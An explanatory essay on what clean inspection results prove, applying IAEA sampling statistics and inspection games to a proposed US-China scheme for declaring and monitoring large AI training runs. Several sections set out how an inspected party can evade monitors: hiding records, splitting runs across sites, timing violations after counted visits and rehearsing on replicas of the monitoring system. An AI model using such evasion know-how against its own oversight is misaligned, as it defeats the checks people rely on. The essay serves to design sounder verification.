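# Evaluating verification mechanisms against adaptive evasion: what a clean inspection result does and does not show

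## What an inspection checks and how a clean result can mislead

Verification means gathering evidence about whether a party keeps a rule it has accepted. Governments do it for arms-control treaties, and auditors do something similar for company accounts. The side seeking assurance is the verifier, and the side it checks is the inspected party. A verification mechanism is any procedure or device that produces such evidence, such as a visit by inspectors, a seismometer, or a log of the jobs a computer has run.

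A clean result means that a completed check found no sign of a violation. How much it proves depends on how likely the check was to detect a violation if there had been one. That likelihood is harder to judge when the inspected party knows how the check works and can adapt its conduct to avoid detection.

Two numbers describe how well a check performs. The detection probability is the chance that it finds a violation of a stated kind and size if one is present. Kind and size matter because a check that reliably catches huge violations may miss nearly all small ones. The false alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that the check wrongly flags. A verifier can usually catch more violations by accepting more false alarms.

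Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives an example from the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. A verifier who treated every doubtful tremor as a test would accuse innocent states, while treating them all as earthquakes would miss real tests. On-site inspections could help with the doubtful cases, but Khrushchev had offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not findings from seismology. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

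A check's coverage is the places, items, sizes, times and activities that it could have detected. Outside that coverage, its detection probability is zero, however good the instruments are. Verifiers also distinguish between correctness, which is whether what the inspected party declared is true, and completeness, which is whether it declared everything it had to. For example, a company can accurately describe every debt on its list but leave one off.

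The question became a practical one for AI in 2026. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune (2026) tied the request to the need to verify that a slowdown is really happening. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dated the next round to 27 November, but it is unclear whether the meeting went ahead. Another Trump–Xi summit is due in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two presidents agreed in November that humans must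 take part in major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### Two states and a data centre

Daley's reference case makes a good running example, and it is more ambitious than anything the United States and China have announced. In it, the two countries agree to declare in advance any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips. A country breaches the agreement if it fails to declare such a run or refuses to let the other monitor it. Training is the computation that creates or changes an AI model, and inference is the computation that runs a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The rule covers only training, but the same chips can do both, which causes much of the difficulty.

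Under Daley's scheme, laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and other monitoring. When the evidence suggests a breach, it asks for managed access, which is a visit with agreed limits on what the visitors see. Daley assumes, but does not try to show, that both governments gain more from avoiding surprise than from hiding their own runs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort.

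Daley's case has no numbers for the records, so the ones here are invented. A data centre in one of the two states ends a three-month period with 1,000 workload records. Each record shows which chips a job used, how long it ran, how much computation it took, and whether it was training or inference. Before the inspectors choose any records, the operator commits to the whole set by handing over a digital fingerprint of it, which would no longer match if anyone changed a record afterwards. The inspectors then draw 100 records at random and compare each with whatever other evidence the agreement lets them see. All 100 fit what the operator has declared, so the inspectors report a clean result.

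Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how broad governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims. Here, the other government wants to know that no undeclared training run above the threshold took place, but the inspectors know only that 100 records, drawn at random from the 1,000 the operator supplied, passed their examination. The operator's commitment prevents it from changing its account after the draw, but the account may have been false from the start or may have left something out. If the 1,000 records are the declaration, it is correct if every record is true, and complete if no record that should be there is missing.

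### How the inspectors could miss a run

Even if the inspected state carried out one undeclared run above the threshold, the inspectors could report a clean result in good faith.

An inspection can come back clean because the inspectors did not sample the falsified record. Suppose that one record in 1,000 gives a false description to conceal a run above the computation threshold. A random sample of 100 records will miss it 90% of the time. Inspectors can reduce this risk by taking a larger sample or by favouring the records that could conceal a large run. A job that used little computation cannot on its own be a run above the threshold, so inspectors can spend less effort on small jobs if they have reason to trust the reported computation.

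The inspectors may instead have drawn the record, examined it and passed it. If their examination cannot tell this sort of training from inference, they will pass the record every time, so a larger sample may help little. They need a better examination, which usually requires more information about each job, and the inspected state has good reasons to refuse that. To judge a workload, a monitor might want utilisation figures, network traffic and details of the training job itself. Daley points out that such data could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable work. So the state restricts the data, which leaves doubt about compliance, and the other side responds by asking for more access. To slow this cycle, Daley proposes what he calls filterability, meaning that a monitoring channel should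 separate the answer about compliance from the secrets around it, and the inspected party should be able to confirm what information left the site. He concedes that whether this can work against a state is still conjecture.

The run may also have lain outside the check's coverage, with no record among the 1,000. Perhaps it took place at a site that the state never declared, or in pieces at several sites with each piece below the threshold. Flawless examination of all 1,000 records would change nothing. The general remedy is wider coverage, but Daley is right to keep the cases apart. A hidden cluster is a detection problem, and it calls for evidence that does not depend on the operator's own records, such as chip inventories, power consumption or satellite images. A run spread across firms or countries is a problem of accounting and attribution. More satellites will not solve that one. The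 parties need a rule for adding the pieces together, and a body that sees enough of the pieces to apply it. (Without such a rule, splitting the run might not even be a violation.)

An inspection can also miss a run because of timing. The run may have ended before the three months began, or started the day after they closed. Strictly speaking, time is part of coverage, but the remedy is different. The verifier already has the right place and the right kind of evidence, and needs to check more often, without notice, or continuously. Inspectors may also find the run too late. If they first read the records at the end of the quarter, the finished model may already exist in several copies. Daley writes that such a regime "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring to produce evidence while training is still under way, with a rapid procedure for challenges.

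A rough calculation shows why these remedies cannot stand in for one another. Let *c* be the chance that the run falls within the places, activities and period that the check covers. Let *s* be the chance that the sample then includes its record, and *r* the chance that the inspectors then recognise what they are looking at. The detection probability is the product of the three:

P(detection) = *c* × *s* × *r*

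With 100 records out of 1,000, *s* is 0.1. If we guess 0.5 for *c* and 0.8 for *r*, the detection probability is the product of the three, 0.04. Doubling the sample raises it to 0.08, and examining every record raises it to 0.4. Perfect recognition with the original sample gives only 0.05. Perfect recognition applied to every record gives 0.5, and more work on those records cannot raise it further because half of the risk lies outside them. The values of *c* and *r* are only guesses, but the detection probability cannot exceed *c* whatever the values are. A verifier that has carefully measured *r* but never estimated *c* therefore does not know even roughly what its scheme's detection probability is. The product is also slightly too high, because it counts a run that the inspectors find too late as a success.

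A clean result can also be correct but misleading because the threshold is out of date, which is easy to confuse with a missed violation. As training methods become more efficient, a run below the threshold may eventually produce the kind of model that the threshold was meant to catch. Daley adds that extra computation at inference can give a model new capabilities without a new training run. Neither case breaks the rule, so better inspection would not help, and the parties have to revise the threshold.

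### Honest mistakes and deliberate evasion

A false or missing record can have an innocent cause, such as a technician labeling a training job as inference, a meter undercounting, or someone forgetting to file a declaration. It can also be the work of an adaptive evader, an inspected party that knows the checks and changes its conduct to pass them. The two cases may look the same to inspectors, but an evader puts the violation where it expects the inspection scheme to be weakest, while honest mistakes occur without regard to the scheme.

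A test on ordinary cases therefore provides little evidence about evasion. Suppose that a detector's developers collect 100 known training jobs and 100 known inference jobs from normal operations. The detector recognises 95 of the training jobs and wrongly flags 2 of the inference jobs. The 95% is the chance of catching a training job that resembles the ones in the test. A job that an honest technician has mislabelled probably does resemble them, since nobody tried to disguise it. An evader would instead look for a job like the five that the detector missed, or one unlike any in the collection. If the evader can reliably produce such jobs, the detector could miss nearly all of them, even though the 95% is still an accurate description of the test.

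The test doesn't show how hard it would be to find a way to evade it. Until someone tries, we can't know whether that might be trivial or might take so much extra computation that nobody would bother.

A verifier can mostly trust the 2% false alarm rate from the same test but should be much more suspicious of the 95% detection rate. Compliant operators have no reason to disguise their work, so a collection of ordinary compliant jobs is the right material for measuring false alarms, at least until ordinary jobs change.

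The same problem arose in the debate over a nuclear test ban. Setting off a nuclear explosion in a large enough underground cavity weakens its seismic signal. Measurements of ordinary explosions did not show how well seismometers would detect one that a state had tried to muffle, which was the question for the treaty. Daley explains that the practical importance of muffling depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction, containment and the other traces an evader would leave. Opponents of a ban relied on the assumptions most favourable to the evader, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the evasion and the consequences of getting caught. So the existence of an evasion does not by itself make a mechanism worthless. Someone has to measure how far it lowers the probability of detection and what burden it places on the evader. Daley wants such tests to use threat models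 that the parties agree on beforehand, with independent replication and confidence intervals.

An evader's ability to choose also changes the meaning of *c* in the calculation above. For an honest party, *c* is the chance that a mistake falls within coverage. An evader decides where and when the run takes place, so it can set *c* to zero if it has a suitable site or period that no check covers. It can also influence *r* somewhat through how it runs and describes the job. The random draw is harder to manipulate. If an operator has committed to its 1,000 records and cannot predict which 100 the inspectors will pick, it cannot influence whether a given false record is sampled, though it can choose beforehand how many to include.

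## What a clean sample shows when nobody is adapting

This section assumes that whoever breaks the rule ignores how the inspectors work. Some of the data centre's 1,000 records are false, scattered among the true ones in no particular pattern, as a careless technician's mistakes would be. The inspectors choose records at random. Working out how much a clean sample proves is then mostly arithmetic. The results are upper limits for the harder case, in which an evader plans around the inspection, because the evader will do so only if it lowers the chance of detection.

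### How likely a sample is to miss everything

Suppose there are *N* records, *d* of them false, and the inspectors draw *n* records. If only one record is false, the sample misses it with probability (*N* − *n*)/*N*, the share of records not drawn. Drawing 100 of 1,000 records gives the 90% in the earlier example.

Now add a second false record. Given that the first one stayed out of the sample, *N* − 1 places remain for the second, and *N* − *n* − 1 of those lie outside the sample. So it also stays out with probability (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Continuing like this for all *d* false records and multiplying gives the exact answer:

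P(miss all) = (*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *d* + 1)/(*N* − *d* + 1)

With ten false records, a sample of 100 misses all of them about 35% of the time.

Inspectors usually need to work backwards. They decide what chance of missing they can accept, written β, and want to know how many records to draw. The exact product is awkward to solve for *n*, but when *d* is small its factors are nearly equal, and (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d* comes very close to it. Setting that equal to β and solving gives

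*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

Nuclear inspectors use this formula. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, gives it in the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* and rounds the result up to a whole number.

With *N* = 1,000, *d* = 10 and β = 0.1, the tenth root of 0.1 is about 0.794, so the formula gives a sample of about 206 records. The exact product gives 205. The formula's figure is slightly too high because each factor in the exact product is a little smaller than the one before it, which makes the true chance of missing everything a little lower than the approximation. The difference is too small to matter for most purposes. Krieger and Burr, two IAEA statisticians, study it in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

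The number of false records matters far more, as the formula shows for a set of 1,000:

| False records | Sample for 90% detection | Sample for 50% detection | Sample for 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 500 | 200 |
| 2 | 684 | 293 | 106 |
| 5 | 370 | 130 | 44 |
| 10 | 206 | 67 | 23 |
| 50 | 46 | 14 | 5 |
| 100 | 23 | 7 | 3 |

Checking a sample of 206 records would find at least one false record 90% of the time if there were ten, but only about 21% of the time if there were one. A clean sample of that size is therefore good evidence that there aren't ten false records, but poor evidence that there isn't one.

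The sample size needed also depends on whether the violation grows with the size of the site. Suppose a much larger data centre keeps 100,000 records. If 1% of them are false, a sample of 230, hardly more than before, is enough for 90% detection. But if the violation takes ten false records however many the site keeps, inspectors need to sample more than 20,000. An undeclared training run is closer to the second case, since a busier site doesn't need more false records to hide the same run.

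### False records that inspectors examine and pass

So far the inspectors have recognised every false record they drew. Let *r* again be the chance that they recognise one. A given false record then leads to detection with probability *rn*/*N*, and the chance of missing all of them becomes roughly

P(miss all) ≈ (1 − *rn*/*N*)^*d*

This binomial approximation treats each false record as an independent trial with the same chance of being detected. For the sample of 206 and ten false records, halving recognition from 100% to 50% lowers detection from 90% to about 66%. With *r* at 43%, a figure from adversarial tests of AI workload monitoring, detection falls to about 60%.

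These losses are smaller than one might expect because a sample of 206 contains about two of the ten false records on average, so inspectors who miss one often get a second chance. They can restore a 90% chance of detection by enlarging the sample to 412 records at 50% recognition, or 479 at 43%. Below about 21% recognition, even examining all 1,000 records would not reach 90%.

All of this assumes that the inspectors' failures are independent, so that passing one false record doesn't make them more likely to pass the next. That is often doubtful, because ten records that conceal parts of the same training run probably look alike, and an examination that cannot recognise one may not recognise any. In the extreme case, there is a 50% chance that the examination works on all ten and a 50% chance that it works on none. The chance of detection is then 45% instead of 66%, and no sample can raise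 it above 50%.

The same caution applies to a second check with a different method. If one check misses a violation 10% of the time and another misses it 20% of the time, both miss it 2% of the time only if their misses are independent. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, does not assume independence without evidence. For two events with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, it puts the probability of both between 0 and 0.1. The second check might therefore add nothing, because it might miss every violation that the first one misses.

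The IAEA separates the same two steps, calling the chance of drawing a defective item the selection probability and the chance of recognising it the identification probability. It defines detection probability as the combination of the two. It also warns that an inspection planned for 90% detection may achieve less, because the sampling formula assumes perfect identification.

### How the IAEA chooses its numbers

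The formula does not determine what *d* or β should be. For *d*, the IAEA starts from the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. This amount allows for losses in processing, so it differs from a critical mass. The current values are 8 kg for plutonium, 8 kg for uranium-233, and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon, the value is 75 kg of uranium-235.

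Inspectors calculate *d* by dividing the significant quantity by the average amount in each item and rounding up. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each. Someone would have to empty ten to obtain the significant quantity of 8 kg, so *d* is 10, and a 90% chance of detection again requires a sample of 206.

The 8 kg could also come from 100 containers, with a tenth of the material missing from each. A sample of only 23 would then have a 90% chance of including at least one affected container, but inspectors would need an instrument accurate enough to detect a 10% shortfall. The IAEA therefore distinguishes gross defects, where most or all of the material is missing, from partial defects and from bias defects, where only a small fraction is gone. It divides the sample among methods suited to each. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*,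 by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, describes how inspectors apply more sensitive measurements to progressively smaller samples. This works because small shortfalls have to affect more items to add up to the same amount.

The calculation assumes that every item holds the same amount. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that this is generally not quite true. If a few containers held 1.6 kg instead of 0.8 kg, emptying five of those would be enough, and the sample of 206 would detect it only about 68% of the time. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models this sort of case, with an operator who empties as few items as possible.

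This problem would probably be much worse in a data centre. The computation threshold is the natural counterpart to the significant quantity, and dividing it by the average computation per record would give a value for *d*. But workloads vary far more than containers in a store. If most jobs are tiny and a few are enormous, *d* could come out in the hundreds even though a run above the threshold fits in one record. This is another reason to concentrate on the largest jobs.

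The IAEA lists three common verification levels for β, with detection probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. At the low level, a sample that meets its target exactly will miss the violation 80% of the time, so a single clean result is weak evidence even if the inspectors have done everything the plan required.

A low detection probability is easier to defend when inspections recur. Ten inspections, each with a 20% chance of detection, would find a violation 89% of the time, provided that the violation stays detectable and each draw is independent of the others. An emptied container may well stay empty, and so remain detectable. A false record also stays in the archive, but inspectors who can't recognise it in January may not recognise it in October either.

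These levels are policy choices. The IAEA now designs an approach for each state, in which a performance target can specify the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The agency chooses the type and frequency of its inspections to meet such targets.

The period matters because late detection may be of little use. The IAEA's inspection goals for a facility have a quantity component, which covers the diversion of a significant quantity over an accounting period, and a timeliness component, which covers a sudden diversion during the year. Timeliness depends on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal components for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 weeks for their pure compounds, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in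 spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20%.

In the 2001 edition of its glossary, which the 2022 edition replaced, the IAEA set explicit timeliness goals of one month for unirradiated material that a state could use directly in a weapon, three months for such material in irradiated form, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation. Intervals could be longer in states where the agency had already concluded that there was no undeclared material. The current edition still links inspection frequency to timeliness goals. One month is longer than the estimated 7 to 10 days for converting metal, so an inspection could meet the goal and still come after the conversion. That estimate leaves out transport and the final assembly of the device, which gives inspectors a little more time.

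For AI, the corresponding interval might be the time an undeclared run takes to produce a finished model, which could be shorter than the three months between inspections at the data centre.

### The rule of three

Sometimes inspectors have no particular *d* in mind. They have examined *n* records, found nothing wrong, and want to say how common false records could still be.

If the true rate of false records were *u*, a sample of *n* independent draws would come back clean with probability (1 − *u*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this falls to 5%:

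(1 − *u*)^*n* = 0.05, so *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations could still have a complication rate of 3%.

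The exact version is worth using for small samples. The protocol for evaluating AI systems in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gave no false signals in a test on 20 components where there was nothing to find. The exact upper limit on its false-signal rate is 13.9%, while the rule of three would give 15%. The protocol counted this as a pass because it was below the 20% set in advance as tolerable, but the paper does not extend the claim to kinds of component outside the test's sampling frame. Plant-health inspectors use much the same arithmetic. Tables from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) show that a sample of 20 from a shipment of 1,000 units will detect an infestation rate of 14% with 95% confidence.

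Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many clean trials. *R-BED* gives 29, 299 and 2,995 as the numbers of clean trials needed to bound a rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

For the data centre's original sample of 100, the rule gives an upper bound of 3%, or 30 of the 1,000 records. The exact bound is slightly lower, at 28, because the inspectors draw from a fixed set without putting records back. Even if they examine the sample perfectly, a clean result is still compatible with 28 false records, and a single one might conceal the run. Inspectors can bound a rate this way, but as NAPPO says of plant shipments, "Sampling can never prove that a pest is truly absent."

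The rule depends on how the inspectors obtained the sample. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* states the conditions as independent events, two possible outcomes, and a constant probability. If the operator picks the 100 records, a clean result may show only that the operator can find 100 good ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point for safety tests of AI models that a clean result bounds the failure rate in the distribution the testers sampled, but not in a different distribution unless something connects the two. All the failures might belong to a type of case that is very rare in the sampled distribution and common elsewhere.

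Cases drawn in groups may not be independent. Suppose the inspectors want 300 records and, to save time, choose 30 customers at random and examine ten records from each. Records from the same customer may be true or false together, so the 300 records carry less information than 300 separate draws. Kaur uses a standard correction, dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 records are worth about 158 and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If each customer's records are either all true or all false, the inspectors have only 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the dependence for the final figure.

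Drawing the 300 records individually from the whole set avoids this problem, even if customers' records resemble one another, because each draw is equally likely to pick any record. It doesn't fix correlated mistakes by the inspectors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) similarly warns that, when evaluating software that reads financial documents, treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent can make the result look much more certain than it is.

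That paper also notes that separate 95% bounds do not give 95% confidence in all of them jointly. Suppose a government wants to be 95% confident about 20 data centres together. A simple, cautious method is to divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, leaving 0.25% for each. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 6, so each site needs about twice as many clean records for the same bound.

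### From detection to belief

A 95% bound of 3% means that if the rate were above 3%, fewer than 5% of such samples would come back clean. None of these figures is the probability that a violation took place. A government deciding how to respond to a clean inspection wants to know that probability, which depends partly on how likely a violation was before the inspection.

Let *p* be that earlier estimate, or prior. As before, *c* is the chance that a violation would fall within the check's coverage. Let *q* be the chance that the check finds a violation that does. For one false record, *q* is *s* × *r* from the earlier calculation. Assume for now that there are no false alarms, so a compliant site always gets a clean result.

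A clean result can come about because there was no violation, which has probability 1 − *p*, or because there was one and the check missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *cq*). The chance of a violation after a clean result is the missed violations as a share of all clean results:

P(violation after a clean result) = *p*(1 − *cq*)/(1 − *pcq*)

If the prior is 10%, 100 of 1,000 inspections would be of sites with a violation. With full coverage and 90% detection, the inspectors would find 90 violations and miss 10. They would also report the 900 compliant sites as clean, so 10 of the 910 clean results, or 1.1%, would be wrong.

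The formula gives these results for other values:

| Coverage *c* | Detection within coverage *q* | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.6% | 6.0% | 36.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 0 | any | 1% | 10% | 50% |

With a 10% prior probability of a violation, the probability after a clean result is 6.0% for full coverage with 43% detection and 5.8% for half coverage with 90% detection. Better instruments could bring the 6.0% down almost to zero, but at half coverage even perfect detection leaves 5.3%. A clean result from a check that doesn't cover the violation at all does not change the prior.

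The first inspection example used made-up figures, with *c* at 0.5 and an overall detection probability of 0.04. With those figures, a clean result lowers a 10% prior only to 9.6%, so the inspection provides almost no reassurance.

Two governments may disagree sharply about the prior. If one starts at 1% and the other at 50%, they will still be far apart after reading the same clean report, though neither has made a mistake. They can agree, however, on the strength of the evidence. In Kaur's formulation, the odds of a violation after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if there is a violation divided by its probability if there is none. Here the ratio is 1 − *cq*, which doesn't depend on the prior. With full coverage and 90% detection, a clean result divides either government's odds by ten.

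Kaur's own calculations for AI models that might give harmful answers show that how much a clean result tells us depends heavily on the rate being tested for. Suppose that a model answers 520 test prompts without a single harmful response. This result lowers the odds that its rate of harmful answers is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14. For 0.1% versus 0.05%, the factor is only about 1.3, because a model with either rate would often give no harmful answers to 520 prompts.

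*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information to form a prior and then carrying the full range of uncertainty forward. It argues against using a supposedly neutral prior or treating the 95% upper bound as the estimate in later calculations. When nobody has yet observed an event, different neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice, and a bound meant to be cautious can have the opposite effect when used to make a decision. For a treaty, a government could at least repeat the calculation with several priors and see whether its decision changes.

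Allowing for false alarms barely changes how much a clean result shows if few compliant sites fail the inspection. If 2% of them fail, the 1.1% in the example is still 1.1% after rounding. But if 2% of true records raise false alarms, a sample of 206 true records would produce about four on average, and fewer than 2% of compliant sites would have none. The inspectors would then need a follow-up procedure to clear the true records, and *r* would have to be reduced to account for any chance that the procedure also clears a false one.

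Repeating an inspection reduces only the part of the risk that the inspection covers. In the case with a 10% prior, half coverage and 90% detection, one clean result leaves a 5.8% chance of a violation. A second independent inspection of the same half, if also clean, lowers that to 5.3%. Further clean inspections of that half can lower it by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, because nearly all the remaining probability is for violations in the half that nobody has inspected.

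## What changes when the inspected party chooses how to cheat

An adaptive evader puts its violation where the check is weakest, so the relevant measure is the worst-case detection probability rather than the average. This is the probability of detection when the evader uses its best available strategy, and it can be zero even when the average is high.

Suppose that the inspected state has two data centres, A and B, and the inspectors can afford one visit per quarter. If an undeclared run took place at A, a visit there would find it 90% of the time. At B, where the records are poorer, a visit would find it only 50% of the time. A visit to the wrong site finds nothing. The inspectors can still choose how often to go to each site:

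| Schedule | Risk to evader at A | Risk to evader at B | Average of the two | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always visit A | 90% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Visit each half the time | 45% | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| Visit A 35.7% of the time | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |

The schedule with the best average is useless, because the evader simply goes to B.

To find the best schedule, let *p* be the chance of visiting A. The evader's risk is 0.9*p* at A and 0.5(1 − *p*) at B. Raising *p* increases one and reduces the other, so the lower of the two is as high as possible when they are equal:

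0.9*p* = 0.5(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.5/1.4 ≈ 0.357

The evader's risk of being caught is then about 32% at either site. The inspectors go more often to the site where they are worse at finding violations, because the evader would otherwise choose to cheat there. No schedule can guarantee a higher chance of detection, because an evader who chooses A with probability 0.357 faces a risk of about 32% wherever the inspectors go.

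With more sites, the best guarantee is 1 divided by the sum of 1/*d* over all the sites, where *d* is the detection probability of a visit to each. A third site like B would lower it from 32% to about 20%. A third site where visits never find anything would lower it to zero. Better instruments would help most at the site where detection is least likely. Making detection at A perfect raises the guarantee only to 33%, while improving B from 50% to 60% raises it to 36%.

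This is a small inspection game, a mathematical model in which an inspector and an inspected party each choose a strategy knowing that the other is doing the same. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, wrote an early one for RAND, an American research organisation. He was concerned that the inspected side might tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample. In his model, the inspector could examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors under a nuclear test ban. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. They treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which a guilty party has some influence over how the data look.

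The example treats a visit as indivisible, but inspectors could also send half a team to each site. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses this choice for two inspected parties. If extra effort brings diminishing returns, inspectors should split it between both parties, without randomizing. If it brings increasing returns, they should concentrate it on one party chosen at random. Suppose a full team finds a violation 60% of the time at either of two identical sites. Sending the team to one site at random gives a 30% chance of detecting a violation at each. Sending half the team to each site is better if a half-team finds a violation 40% of the time, but worse if it finds one only 10% of the time.

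### Visits that the evader can count

An evader can also choose when to cheat, and it learns from each inspection. In another of Dresher's games, the inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party can count the visits. Von Stengel (2014) solves a general version in *Recursive Inspection Games*.

Suppose inspectors can make one visit in three months, and an evader wants to cheat once. A visit in the month of the violation always finds it, and the evader would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. The obvious schedule gives each month a one-third chance of the visit, but it lets the evader wait for the visit and cheat the month after, without risk. This works if the visit comes in the first or second month, which happens two-thirds of the time. If two months pass without a visit, the evader knows that the inspectors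 will come in the third, and complies.

In von Stengel's solution, an inspector with *n* periods and *m* visits left should visit now with probability

*s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/*s*(*n*, *m*)

When the penalty equals the gain, *s*(*n*, *m*) is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(*n*, 0) to C(*n*, *m*). For the first month, *s*(3, 1) is 1 + 3 = 4 and *s*(2, 0) is 1, so the chance of a visit is 1/4. If the inspector still hasn't used the visit, the chance rises to 1/3 in the second month and 1 in the third. The visit therefore comes in the first month 25% of the time, in the second 25%, and in the third 50%. An evader who waits for the visit before cheating now succeeds only half the time. Cheating in the first month succeeds with probability 3/4 and fails with probability 1/4, a net expected gain of half a success, which is no better than waiting.

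An inspector normally doesn't know whether a violation has already succeeded in their absence. Von Stengel shows that the best inspection schedule is the same either way, provided that the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward.

Much of the evader's advantage comes from knowing when the inspector has run out of visits. If the inspector instead visited each month with an independent one-in-three chance, there would still be one visit per quarter on average, but no month would be safe for the evader. The evader's net expected gain would fall from a half to a third. However, the inspection budget would be irregular, since some quarters would have three visits and others none.

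### When the risk of getting caught deters

A 32% chance of detection may be enough if the purpose is to deter cheating. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) says that an inspection scheme should ideally induce the inspected party to behave legally.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this idea to AI. He takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the notion of a covert adversary, a party that is willing to cheat but wants to stay hidden. Let *q* be its risk of detection, *G* its gain from cheating undetected, and *L* its loss if caught, both compared with complying. It cheats if

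(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*

This means that *q* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss from getting caught is 2.5 times the gain from success, the threshold is 1/3.5, or about 29%. Under the even split between A and B, the evader can cheat at B with a 25% risk of being caught. Its expected gain is 0.75*G* − 0.25 × 2.5*G*, or 0.125*G*, so it cheats. Under the schedule that equalises the risk at 32%, the same calculation gives an expected loss of 0.125*G*, so it complies. The inspectors have the same instruments and make the same number of visits in both cases.

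The IAEA uses detection probability levels of 90%, 50% and 20%. A 90% chance of detection deters cheating if the loss from being caught is more than a ninth of the gain from cheating undetected, a 50% chance if the loss exceeds the gain, and a 20% chance only if the loss is more than four times the gain.

Covert cheating is harder to sustain if it takes many separate acts. Cankaya points out that an openly hostile attacker can keep trying, whereas a covert one loses if it is detected even once. If each attempt carried a 32% risk of detection, five independent attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one detection. But he notes that an evader can rehearse in secret on a replica of the monitoring system and use only methods that have proved reliable. Its attempts would then be far from independent, and the 86% could be much too high. Cankaya still considers evasion demanding, because each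 attempt has to get past every layer of defence at once.

The deterrence condition also assumes that the inspectors know *G* and *L*, which they usually don't. In the example, if the evader valued success 20% more than the inspectors thought, with the same loss, the threshold would rise to 32.4%, and the better schedule would no longer deter cheating. The evader's estimate of *q* may also differ from the inspectors', so an overconfident government may cheat at a risk that would deter a better-informed one.

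The gain may also differ between sites. Suppose that A has more chips, so that a hidden run there is worth 1.5*G*, while the loss stays at 2.5*G*. Deterrence now requires a 37.5% risk at A but still 29% at B. If the risk is 32% at both sites, cheating at A is still worthwhile. Visiting A 42% of the time makes the risk 37.8% at A and 29% at B, which is just enough to deter cheating at both.

The assumption that violations will be punished is probably the weakest one for a treaty between great powers. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) examined whether the risk of detection deters a violator only if it fears consequences that outweigh the gain. The consequences it considered were world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further.

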